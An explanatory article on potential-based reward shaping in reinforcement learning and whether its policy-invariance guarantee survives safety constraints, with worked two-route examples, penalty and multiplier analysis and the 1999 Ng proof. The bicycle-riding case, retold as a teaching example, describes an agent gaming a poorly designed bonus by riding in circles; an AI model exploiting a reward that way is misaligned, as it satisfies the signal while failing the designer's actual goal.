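# Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning under Safety Constraints

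## What are reward shaping and safety constraints, and why combine them?

Reward shaping is a way to speed up reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program acting in an environment) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The designer adds an extra reward for apparent progress, to guide the agent before it first completes the task. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer gives every state a score Φ, and the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in score, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that an extra reward of this form does not change which behaviour is best.

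Safety constraints limit what the agent may do while pursuing reward, for instance how often a robot may bump into a wall. They tend to slow learning, which makes shaping attractive. But the 1999 proof covers only problems without constraints, and a bonus that draws an agent toward its goal may also lead it into danger along the way.

### Rewards, policies and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each state. The return of a run is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where Rₜ is the reward on step t. J_r(π) is the expected return of an agent that follows π from the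 start, and an optimal policy maximizes J_r.

Most learning algorithms use two related quantities. V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy, so it equals the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′). An agent with accurate Q values for the optimal policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q in each state.

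The two-route example is a five-state toy problem constructed for illustration. The agent starts in S and makes one choice. The action "short" takes it from S through H to G, and the action "long" takes it from S through A and B to G. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, Q(S, short) = 0.9 because the reward arrives on the second step, and Q(S, long) = 0.9² = 0.81 because it arrives on the third. If reward is the only consideration, the best policy always takes short.

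### Why sparse rewards slow learning

The reward in this example is sparse because the agent receives none until it reaches G. This is harmless with five states. But suppose a task gives a reward only after ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and any wrong choice ends the run. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 4¹⁰ runs, or roughly once in a million. Until its first success, all its estimates stay at zero and it has no basis for preferring one action to another.

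After finding the reward once, the agent must still connect it to the early choices that led there. A very simple learner starts with all estimates at zero and, after each step, replaces its estimate of Q(s, a) with the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. On its first run down the long route of the two-route example, only the estimate at B changes, to 1. On the second run, the estimate at A becomes 0.9, and on the third, Q(S, long) reaches 0.81. On the short route, the first choice gets credit on the second run. For this learner, the first choice on a route of n steps gets no credit until the nth successful run.

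Learning is hard when feedback is rare, as a bicycle simulation from the 1990s shows. Randløv (1998) described the simulation in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), an article for the Danish magazine KVANT. The agent, at the Niels Bohr Institute, had only one form of feedback, a punishment when the bicycle fell over. At each time step it received the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars, and it chose how hard to turn the bars and whether to shift its weight. Suppose it turns the bars slightly one way, then the other, then back, and the bicycle falls. The agent can't tell from the punishment alone which of those moves was the mistake.

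Randløv put part of the blame for slow learning on this sparse feedback. In one training series, the longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. On average, the 40 agents fell about 500 times before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. The agents used eligibility traces, a fading memory of recent actions that lets the learner spread credit and blame over many steps at once. Without them, the simple learner above would presumably have done worse. Randløv also saw an advantage in sparse feedback, because the designer only has to specify which outcomes are good or bad and need not know how to solve the task.

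### Reward shaping and the bicycle that went in circles

Shaping is meant to keep that advantage and reduce the delay. The designer adds a bonus F(s, a, s′) to the task reward R, and the agent trains on R + F. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes it part of the definition that the designer still judges the agent's performance by R alone. The bonus is only there to help the agent learn, so it has failed if the agent learns a policy that scores well on R + F and badly on R.

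*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) first trained an agent to balance a bicycle, then gave it the harder task of balancing while riding to a particular place. In the first experiments on this task, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the roughly half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and moving away without penalty on the other half. The learning algorithm was working correctly, since circling was a good policy under the reward they had written.

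The case has become a standard warning, but retellings differ on a detail. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent circled the goal at varying distances. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote a passage from the 1998 paper that puts the circles around the starting point. The original should take precedence, though the mechanism is the same either way, because any closed loop that gets nearer to the goal for part of the lap earns the bonus on every lap.

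Klassen reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward gives 3 − 1 = 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back again leaves the agent 1 better off. It can repeat this forever, and eventually the total exceeds anything it could get by finishing. A bonus of 1.5 would fix this case, because the same loop would lose 0.5. But the safe size depends on the step penalties, which a designer may not know in advance. Ng and colleagues looked for a form of bonus that is safe whatever the task reward is. They traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses that lack the potential-based form.

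### Constraints, penalties and the price of risk

Now suppose that entering H in the two-route example has a cost of 1. H might be a patch of ice on a robot's path. This cost is separate from the reward, and the designer requires its expected discounted total, J_c, to be at most a limit d, which is 0.25 in the example. An MDP with such a cost and limit is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and a policy that satisfies every constraint is feasible. The problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest J_r.

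An agent that takes the short route with probability p has an expected cost of J_c = p, because that route enters H on the first step, before any discounting. Its expected return is J_r = 0.9p + 0.81(1 − p) = 0.81 + 0.09p. The return rises with p, so the agent should take the short route as often as the limit allows, a quarter of the time.

| Policy | J_r | J_c | Feasible with d = 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
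| Always short | 0.90 | 1 | No |
| Always long | 0.81 | 0 | Yes |
| Short with probability 0.25 | 0.8325 | 0.25 | Yes |

The best feasible policy is therefore random. Mixing the routes gets 0.8325, while the best feasible policy without randomness takes the long route and gets 0.81. In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that picks a definite action in each state.

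A more familiar way to discourage an agent from entering H is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward each time it does so. The multiplier λ links this penalty to the constraint by combining reward and cost in a single objective, J_r − λ(J_c − d). For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising this objective is the same as subtracting λ from the agent's reward for each unit of cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute much of the popularity of expected-cost constraints to the fact that, if reward and cost share a discount factor, a weighted sum of the two has a value function like any other reward.

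In the two-route example, no fixed penalty λ singles out the right mixture, p = 0.25. The combined objective is 0.81 + 0.09p − λ(p − 0.25). If λ is below 0.09, the best policy always takes short and breaks the limit. If λ is above 0.09, the best policy always takes long and gives up return that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 0.09, every value of p scores 0.8325, so the right mixture scores no better than a policy that enters H on every run.

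The effect of a penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent takes the long route, since 0.9 − 0.1 is less than 0.81. If the reward at G doubles, the routes yield 1.8 and 1.62 before the penalty, so with the same penalty the agent takes the short route and enters H every time. The constrained solution stays at p = 0.25 in both cases. The designer specifies how much risk is acceptable, and the right penalty follows from the problem. This matters more in a large task, where nobody can work out the critical penalty by hand.

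Fixed penalties are simple because any standard algorithm can handle a fixed multiplier, as Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) note in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The usual alternative is to learn λ during training, raising it when J_c exceeds d and lowering it when J_c is below d. Chow and colleagues add that this can be numerically unstable and that the resulting policy is safe only in the limit of long training.

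The two-route example shows why. Suppose the agent always adopts the best policy for the current λ, and after each round λ changes by a small step proportional to J_c − d. When λ is below 0.09, the agent always takes the short route, J_c − d is 0.75, and λ rises. When λ is above 0.09, the agent always takes the long route, J_c − d is −0.25, and λ falls a third as fast as it rose. In the long run, the agent spends about a quarter of its rounds on the short route. Its average cost converges to the limit, even though every policy it used had a cost of either 0 or 1.

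### Three meanings of "safe"

Calling a method safe can mean different things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

The weakest common meaning of safety is that the final policy meets an expected-cost limit. Wachi and colleagues call this formulation one of the most popular, and it is the one solved above. It puts no limit on what happens during training, and it limits only the average cost of the final policy. The best feasible policy in the two-route example enters H on one run in four, which is safe in this sense because the designer set d at 0.25. Another formulation in the survey requires the total cost of every run to stay at or below the limit with probability 1. If the limit is still 0.25, only the long route is allowed, because one visit to H has a cost of 1.

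A second meaning is that, with high confidence, no policy update makes violations worse, where a violation is the amount by which J_c exceeds d. A learner whose probability of taking short goes from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.4 meets this requirement at each update, even though it stays over the limit throughout. A learner that goes from 0 to 1 and then settles at 0.25 fails it badly but still ends with a feasible policy. The requirement holds only with high confidence because the learner has to estimate J_c from a finite number of runs. If it takes short a quarter of the time, an estimate from 20 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.10, which is too coarse to tell a true cost of 0.20 from one of 0.30.

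Chow and colleagues have a related but stricter goal, which is to keep every policy used during training under the limit. Their method starts from a policy known to be feasible and uses it to construct a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a budget for future cost. The budget at the start is at most d. A new policy is admissible if, in every state, the expected cost of the next step plus the expected budget of the next state does not exceed the current budget. Any admissible policy also meets the overall limit. However, the proof uses exact expected costs, and an agent that learns from samples has only estimates, so the confidence problem arises again.

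The strictest meaning is that no forbidden event occurs at any step of training. Wachi and colleagues describe work of this kind for planetary exploration and medical treatment, where the cost must stay under a threshold at every time step with probability 1, including while the agent is learning. If entering H is forbidden in this sense, the agent may never take the short route, and the best it can do is 0.81, a small loss of 0.0225 compared with the expected-cost solution. The greater difficulty is that the agent cannot discover that H is dangerous by going there. Somebody has to supply that information beforehand, for example through a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation.

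### Why combine them

Constraints can slow learning by lengthening the path to the reward. An agent that must avoid H needs three steps to reach G instead of two, so the simple learner described earlier needs three successful runs before its first choice gets any credit. In the task with ten correct choices in a row, a detour of two more choices cuts the chance of finding the reward by random choices from about one in a million to about one in 17 million. A constraint that rules out a large useless region could instead shorten the search. But when the quickest route is also the risky one, the agent has to go further before it learns anything from the task reward, which strengthens the case for intermediate guidance.

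Slow learning is a safety problem when the agent learns on real equipment. Five hundred falls are harmless in a simulator but would wreck a real bicycle. Chow and colleagues give the example of a robot that should avoid actions that irrevocably harm its hardware, whether or not it is exploring. If shaping cuts the number of runs an agent needs, it may also cut the number of accidents, though this depends on which states the bonus leads the agent through as it learns.

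Shaping can easily send the agent the wrong way. In the two-route example, suppose the designer adds 0.1 for every step that brings the agent closer to G, measured by the fewest steps remaining. Both steps of the short route earn this bonus, so its return is now 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.09 = 1.09. On the long route, the step from S to A earns no bonus because S and A are both two steps from G, but the next two steps do, and the return is 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.981. The short route's advantage has grown from 0.09 to 0.109, so a penalty of 0.1 for entering H no longer keeps the agent on the long route, and the agent enters H on every run. With the limit J_c ≤ 0.25 in place of the penalty, the best feasible policy for the shaped reward still takes the short route only a quarter of the time.

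## Why does potential-based shaping leave the best policy unchanged?

In the two-route example, the bonus of 0.1 for each step closer to G favoured the short route. Potential-based bonuses cannot favour any route, because their total is the same for every route from a given start state.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Ng and colleagues proved their theorem for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. The designer can choose the scores Φ freely, and the agent trains on R + F, with F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as before. If γ is below 1, the theorem holds without further assumptions. If γ = 1, returns could grow without limit, and Klassen lists two extra conditions. The task must have an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it gets no more reward, and the agent must reach that state with probability 1 whatever policy it follows.

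The theorem states that the potential-based form is sufficient for leaving the best policy unchanged, since if F has this form, R + F and R have the same optimal policies. The form is also necessary in the sense that if no Φ produces F, then there are some transition probabilities and some reward R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates both parts of the theorem in this form.

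The designer has to know γ, but doesn't have to know the transition probabilities or the task reward. This is the main reason the theorem is useful in practice, since a designer who knew all three could compute the best policy directly.

### Why the bonuses cancel

Consider a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The bonus on the first step is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The bonus on the next step is γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and because it arrives one step later, it counts for γ times as much, or γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). When we add the two, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. The same happens at every later state, and after n steps the total is

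γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

This is called a telescoping sum. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as the run continues. If the run stops at a terminal state such as G, setting Φ to 0 there removes the term. Either way, the bonuses over the whole run add up to −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't change because it doesn't control where it starts.

Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same constant, from J_r(π) to J_r(π) − Φ(s₀). If the start state is random, the constant is the average of Φ over the possible start states. This result is stronger than the theorem, which covers only optimal policies, because it preserves the ranking of all policies and the differences between their returns. As Klassen points out, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. A policy within 0.01 of the best shaped return is also within 0.01 of the best task return, which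 matters because training rarely ends at an exact optimum.

Q values shift in a similar way. If the agent takes action a in state s, the bonuses from that point on add up to −Φ(s), whatever a is. So Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The value of every action in s shifts by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

Klassen's slides reach this result by another proof, which works one step at a time and never sums over a whole run. It starts from the Bellman equation, which the optimal Q values of the original problem satisfy:

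Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)].

Here E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again inside the maximum:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with R + F as the reward and Q\* − Φ as the values. When γ is below 1 the equation has only one solution, so Q\* − Φ must be the optimal Q values of the shaped problem.

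The word "potential" comes from physics. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the comparison with conservative force fields such as gravity, where moving between two points takes the same energy along every path. The paper treats the shaping term as a discounted version of a gradient and the return as a discounted version of a line integral.

### The two routes with a potential

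Suppose the designer of the two-route example chooses Φ(S) = 0.5, Φ(H) = 0.8, Φ(A) = 0.6, Φ(B) = 0.8 and Φ(G) = 0. On the short route, the step from S to H has a bonus of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the step from H to G has a bonus of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The table gives the totals for both routes.

| Route | Bonus on each step | Discounted total | Return without shaping | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
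| Short | 0.22, −0.80 | 0.22 − 0.72 = −0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Long | 0.04, 0.12, −0.80 | 0.04 + 0.108 − 0.648 = −0.50 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

Both returns fall by exactly 0.5, which is Φ(S), so the short route is still ahead by 0.09. The drop comes at the last step, where entering G now brings 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 instead of 1, because the designer has in effect given part of the reward early and deducted it on arrival.

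The scores don't have to be accurate. Suppose the designer misjudges A and sets Φ(A) = 5. The step from S to A then has a bonus of 4, but the next step has a bonus of 0.72 − 5 = −4.28. The discounted bonuses on the long route still total 4 − 3.852 − 0.648 = −0.5. An agent may well head for A while it is still learning, but it will prefer the short route once its estimates are accurate.

### Why going in circles cannot pay

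In Klassen's row of states, a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction let the agent gain reward by going forward and back forever. A potential that rises by 3 from each state to the next gives the same bonus for a step forward, but −3 for a step back. With the ordinary reward of −1 per step, a step forward is worth 2 and a step back −4. Going forward and back therefore totals −2, the same as without shaping. With a potential-based bonus, the bicycle agent that rode in circles would likewise have lost on one half of each lap what it gained on the other.

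Bahrpeyma warns against saying that a loop produces no shaping reward, since individual steps in it can have positive bonuses. With discounting, every step can have one. Suppose γ = 0.9 and Φ is 0 at the goal and −10 everywhere else. A step between any two non-goal states then has a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, so an agent could wander forever and collect 1 on every step.

But the agent would gain nothing by looping. Those bonuses add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Stepping straight into the goal also earns a bonus of 0 + 10 = 10, and wandering for one step before entering the goal earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. However long the agent waits, its bonuses total 10, which is −Φ(s₀). The bonuses therefore give it no reason to prefer looping to the alternatives, and waiting delays the task reward.

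### Shaping as a head start

None of this describes how an agent behaves while it is still learning. For Q-learning, a standard algorithm, Wiewiora (2003) found in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the bonuses has the same effect as leaving them out and starting the Q estimates at Φ.

A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates. After each step it moves Q(s, a) some fraction of the way toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward it just received. (The simple learner in the two-route example moves all the way.) Wiewiora compares two such learners. One starts its table at zero and receives the bonuses. The other gets no bonuses, but starts every estimate in state s at Φ(s). Suppose both go through the same experience. The first learner's error, the gap between its target and its current estimate, is

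r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The second learner's table holds Q + Φ, so its error is

r + γ(max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

These two expressions are the same, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount. Their tables therefore still differ by Φ(s) after this update and, by induction, after every later one.

In the two-route example, after one run along each route, the learner with bonuses has estimates of 0.22 for short and 0.04 for long. The learner that started from Φ has 0.72 and 0.54. Both prefer short by 0.18. A learner with neither the bonuses nor the Φ starting values would still have zero for both. The early preference for short happens to be correct here, but it comes entirely from the designer's scores, because Φ(H) is higher than Φ(A). If the scores of H and A were swapped, both learners would at first prefer long.

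Equal updates lead to equal behaviour only if the learners also choose actions in a suitable way. Wiewiora's condition is that the choice depends on the differences between the Q values in a state and ignores their absolute size. He calls such policies "advantage-based", and they include most of those in common use:

- The greedy rule picks the action with the highest estimate.
- The ε-greedy rule does the same, except that with a small probability ε it picks at random.
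- The Boltzmann rule, or softmax, picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimate, divided by a temperature.

A rule that picked actions in proportion to the raw estimates would fail the condition. The learner with bonuses would take short about 85% of the time (0.22/0.26), and the other learner would take it about 57% of the time (0.72/1.26).

Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other methods related to Q-learning, including versions with eligibility traces. For problems with discrete states, he advises initializing the Q-value table with Φ instead of adding bonuses. Shaping may still be useful when states are continuous, because there is no table to initialize. Bahrpeyma adds that the equivalence should not be assumed for arbitrary learning rules or for nonlinear approximators, such as the neural networks used in most current reinforcement learning.

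A poor potential can make learning very slow, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged, because a potential acts as a set of initial Q values. Wiewiora cites earlier work by Koenig and Simmons on tasks where the agent must reach a goal. If the initial Q values are too low, reaching the goal even once can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, initial values that are too high keep that time polynomial.

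### The 1999 experiments

The shift in values suggests setting Φ(s) to V\*(s), the optimal value of s. Every state in the shaped problem then has an optimal value of zero, which Klassen notes would make learning easy. In the two-route example, this means setting Φ(S) = 0.9, Φ(H) = 1, Φ(A) = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 1. Every step then has a shaped reward of zero except the step from S to A, which has −0.09. The agent therefore receives a penalty equal to the value it loses by going to A, on the step where it makes that mistake. Nobody knows V\* before training, so Ng and colleagues tested rough approximations.

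Their first task was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent could try to move in any of four directions. The move succeeded with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent went in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting. Since an attempt to move toward the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress from most positions, Ng and colleagues estimated the value of a state as

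Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8,

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical squares. They compared learning with Φ₀, with half of Φ₀, and without shaping.

With Φ₀, each square of progress brings a bonus of 1/0.8 = 1.25. An attempt to move toward the goal makes 0.8 squares of progress on average, for an average bonus of 1, which cancels the step penalty. An attempt to move away has an average total of −2. With half of Φ₀, the average totals are −0.5 and −1.5. Without shaping, both are −1, and the agent can't tell the two attempts apart until it has learned something about what happens after them.

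In another task, the agent had to pick up numbered flags on a grid in order before going to the goal. A state here has to include which flags the agent already holds, as well as its position. With four flags and the goal there are five stages, and the potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of stages completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag. It has no information about where the agent is between flags, so all the guidance arrives when the agent picks one up. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁.

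They reported that distance-based and subgoal-based potentials like these can substantially reduce learning time. But the tasks favoured shaping. On an open grid, distance to the goal is close to the true value function, so Φ₀ already gave the agent most of what it had to learn. The experiments show that a good potential helps, but they have little bearing on problems where the designer's guess is poor or the direct path is dangerous.

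### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

For the necessity half, suppose the bonus F depends on s, a and s′. The sum of its discounted values along a run from s either is the same for every such run or differs between some runs.

If the total discounted bonus from a state s is the same for every route, we can write it as −Φ(s). A run that begins with a step from s to s′ then has a total of F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′), because the total from s′ is discounted by γ. Setting this equal to −Φ(s) gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). So any bonus whose total doesn't depend on the route is potential-based, which Jenner and colleagues prove formally.

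If the total bonus from F differs between two runs from the same state, we can construct a task in which adding F changes the best policy. We let the agent choose between the two runs and set the task reward so that the run with the smaller bonus is better, but by less than the difference in bonuses. With F added, the other run has the higher total reward.

In the two-route example with a penalty of 0.1 for entering H, the bonus of 0.1 for each step closer to G changed the best route from the long one to the short one. The bonus added 0.019 more to the short route than to the long one, which was more than the long route's original lead of 0.01.

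Without the penalty, the same bonus does no harm, because the short route is best with or without the bonus. Necessity means that a bonus without the potential-based form changes the best policy in some task, though not necessarily the designer's. Ng and colleagues include this qualification in their abstract, writing that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Bahrpeyma observes that people sometimes read the theorem as requiring every useful bonus to be potential-based, which it does not.

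However, some kinds of knowledge don't give the designer more bonuses to choose from. Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows which moves are impossible, for instance that a robot on a grid can't jump diagonally, but knows nothing else about the transitions or the reward. They prove that even then, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, provided that whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them.

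The necessity half also covers only bonuses that depend on the current step. Researchers have looked beyond this limit mainly because of intrinsic motivation, in which an agent gets bonuses for novelty or surprise, which depend on what it has already seen. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lets Φ depend on any variables and proves that the optimal policies stay optimal if the terms left over after telescoping don't depend on the agent's current action. Bahrpeyma describes a later method for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, which doesn't restrict the bonuses but subtracts each one in full before the run ends.

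*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one, using a potential that depends on state, action and time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. If Φ depends on the action, the values of different actions in the same state can shift by different amounts, so the cancellation no longer preserves their ranking by itself.

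### Other changes that keep the optimal policies

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which changes to the reward leave the optimal policies unchanged when the designer knows the MDP completely. They were studying how to infer rewards from behaviour, where an observer watching an optimal agent cannot tell apart two rewards that have the same optimal policies.

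Their condition for replacing R₁ with R₂ is that some function Ψ on states satisfies

E[R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Ψ acts as the value function of the new reward, so the condition amounts to requiring that the same actions come out best. The bonus of 0.1 passes this test in the two-route example without the penalty. With Ψ(S) = 1.09, Ψ(H) = 1.1 and Ψ(A) = 1.09, the short route gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.09, which equals Ψ(S), and the long route gives 0.9 × 1.09 = 0.981, which is less. The difficulty is that the designer has to know which actions are optimal in order to run the test, and somebody who knows that has little need for shaping.

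This family of changes includes several narrower ones. One multiplies every reward by a positive constant. Another, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the designer can add 0.2 to the reward for reaching one and subtract 0.2 from the reward for reaching the other without changing any Q value.

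| Change to the reward | Effect on Q values | Ranking of all policies | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Shift by −Φ(s) | Unchanged | γ |
| Positive scaling | Multiplied by a constant | Unchanged | Nothing |
| S′-redistribution | None | Unchanged | Transition probabilities |
| Any change that passes the Ψ test | Almost any | May change below the top | Transition probabilities and optimal actions |

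Skalse and colleagues also consider agents that follow a Boltzmann rule with a fixed temperature, choosing better actions more often but not always. Only potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution and combinations of the two leave these agents' policies unchanged. Even positive scaling alters them, because doubling every reward doubles the gaps between the actions' values and makes the agent choose the best action more often.

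A change that passes the Ψ test keeps the best action best, but it can reorder the others. Suppose S had a third action with a return of 0.50, and the designer added a bonus of 0.35 for taking it. The short route, at 0.90, would still be best, so an optimal agent free to take it would behave as before. But the third action would now score 0.85 and overtake the long route at 0.81, which no potential-based bonus could cause. If a safety rule closed the short route, the agent would choose the third action over the long route, even though its return without the bonus is only 0.50.

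## Does the guarantee still hold when the agent must obey constraints?

Potential-based shaping also leaves the best feasible policy of a CMDP unchanged, provided that the designer shapes only the reward. This holds because shaping shifts J_r by the same constant for every policy. The 1999 theorem is not enough by itself because it covers only policies that are optimal without constraints, and the best feasible policy is often not one of them. If the designer also shapes the cost, the cost limit must be adjusted too, and for some kinds of limit no single adjustment works.

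### Why the 1999 theorem is not enough

In the two-route example, an agent that is greedy with respect to Q\* always takes the short route and breaks the limit. The best feasible policy takes that route on a quarter of runs. It isn't optimal without the limit, so a theorem about unconstrained optimal policies doesn't cover it.

The best feasible policy need not be very random. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a result by Feinberg and Shwartz for problems with one constraint, a fixed start state and the same discount factor for reward and cost. Such problems have an optimal policy that randomizes in at most one state, and only between two actions. In the two-route example, that state is S.

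The best feasible policy can also depend on where runs begin. Suppose the agent starts in S on half of its runs and in B on the rest. Runs from B go straight to G and add nothing to J_c, so J_c = 0.5p, and the limit of 0.25 now allows p = 0.5. If at most a quarter of runs begin in S, the agent may take the short route every time. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example of the same effect, in which the optimal policy is random for all but two start distributions.

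An ordinary MDP doesn't have this problem, because one policy can be best from every start state. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) explains that under a shared resource limit, an agent can't choose the best action in each state independently of the other states. In the example, the harmless runs from B leave more of the allowance for runs from S.

Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a CMDP must be solved again when the start distribution changes. This matters to a designer who starts some training runs near the goal to make the reward easier to find. If half the training runs begin in B, the agent learns p = 0.5, which is twice the permitted risk once every run begins in S. Reward shaping also helps with sparse rewards, but doesn't change the constrained problem in this way.

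A bonus can preserve the best unrestricted policy and still lead to a worse policy under a constraint. Suppose the third action, introduced at the end of the previous section with a return of 0.50 and a bonus of 0.35, has no cost. Under the cost limit, the best feasible policy for the shaped reward takes the short route on a quarter of runs and the third action on the rest. Its shaped return is 0.8625, but its true return is 0.60, whereas the best feasible policy for the true reward returns 0.8325.

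### Shaping only the reward

The bonus F changes only the reward. The transition probabilities, the cost signal and the limit stay the same, so shaping doesn't change any policy's J_c or which policies are feasible. As the previous section showed, shaping lowers the return of every policy by E[Φ(s₀)], the average potential of the start states. This amount is the same for every policy, so shaping doesn't change which feasible policy has the highest return.

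Shaping with the potential from the previous section changes the expected return in the two-route example from 0.81 + 0.09p to 0.31 + 0.09p. Both expressions increase with p, so the agent should still choose the largest p the limit allows. At p = 0.25, shaping lowers the return by 0.5, from 0.8325 to 0.3325.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) proves that the shift holds for every policy from a given start state. The short derivation above extends this result to CMDPs, and *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) states the same conclusion as a corollary of earlier work.

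The derivation holds even if policies are random, change over time or depend on the agent's whole history. It also holds if the set of policies is restricted, for instance to those that a particular neural network can represent. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves, under continuity and compactness conditions, that an optimal policy also exists in constrained problems with continuous states. The shift also applies to these problems if Φ is bounded.

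Reward shaping also leaves the regret of imperfect policies unchanged. Tercan and Ozay measure a policy's regret by the amount δ by which it breaks the limit, and by how far its return falls below the best return available if the limit were looser by δ. Shaping doesn't affect δ, and it lowers both returns by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same.

The derivation does fail when the constraint depends on the reward. Wachi and colleagues mention a formulation, useful in finance, that limits the variance of the return. If every run starts in the same state, shaping shifts every return by the same amount and the variance does not change. But suppose half the runs start in S and half in B, and the agent always takes the long route. The unshaped returns are 0.81 and 1, and their variance is about 0.009. The shaped returns are 0.31 and 0.20, and their variance is about 0.003. A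 variance limit of 0.005 would therefore rule out this policy before shaping but allow it afterwards.

### Penalties and multipliers

Reward shaping lowers the combined objective J_r − λ(J_c − d) by E[Φ(s₀)] for every policy and every λ. It therefore changes neither the best policies for a given λ nor the value of λ that solves the constrained problem. In the two-route example the objective goes from

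0.81 + 0.09p − λ(p − 0.25) to 0.31 + 0.09p − λ(p − 0.25).

At λ = 0.09, the terms in p cancel in both expressions, which leaves 0.8325 and 0.3325. The routes are therefore equally good at the same value of λ with and without shaping.

For a fixed λ and a shared discount factor, the 1999 theorem applies directly, because R − λC, where C is the cost of a step, is an ordinary reward. But this isn't enough to solve the constrained problem, because at λ = 0.09 some of the optimal policies violate the constraints.

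In general, the solutions of the constrained problem are only some of the optimal policies of the penalised problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that the two sets coincide if the objective includes a strictly convex regulariser, such as a bonus for randomness in the choice of action, and the constraint leaves some slack.

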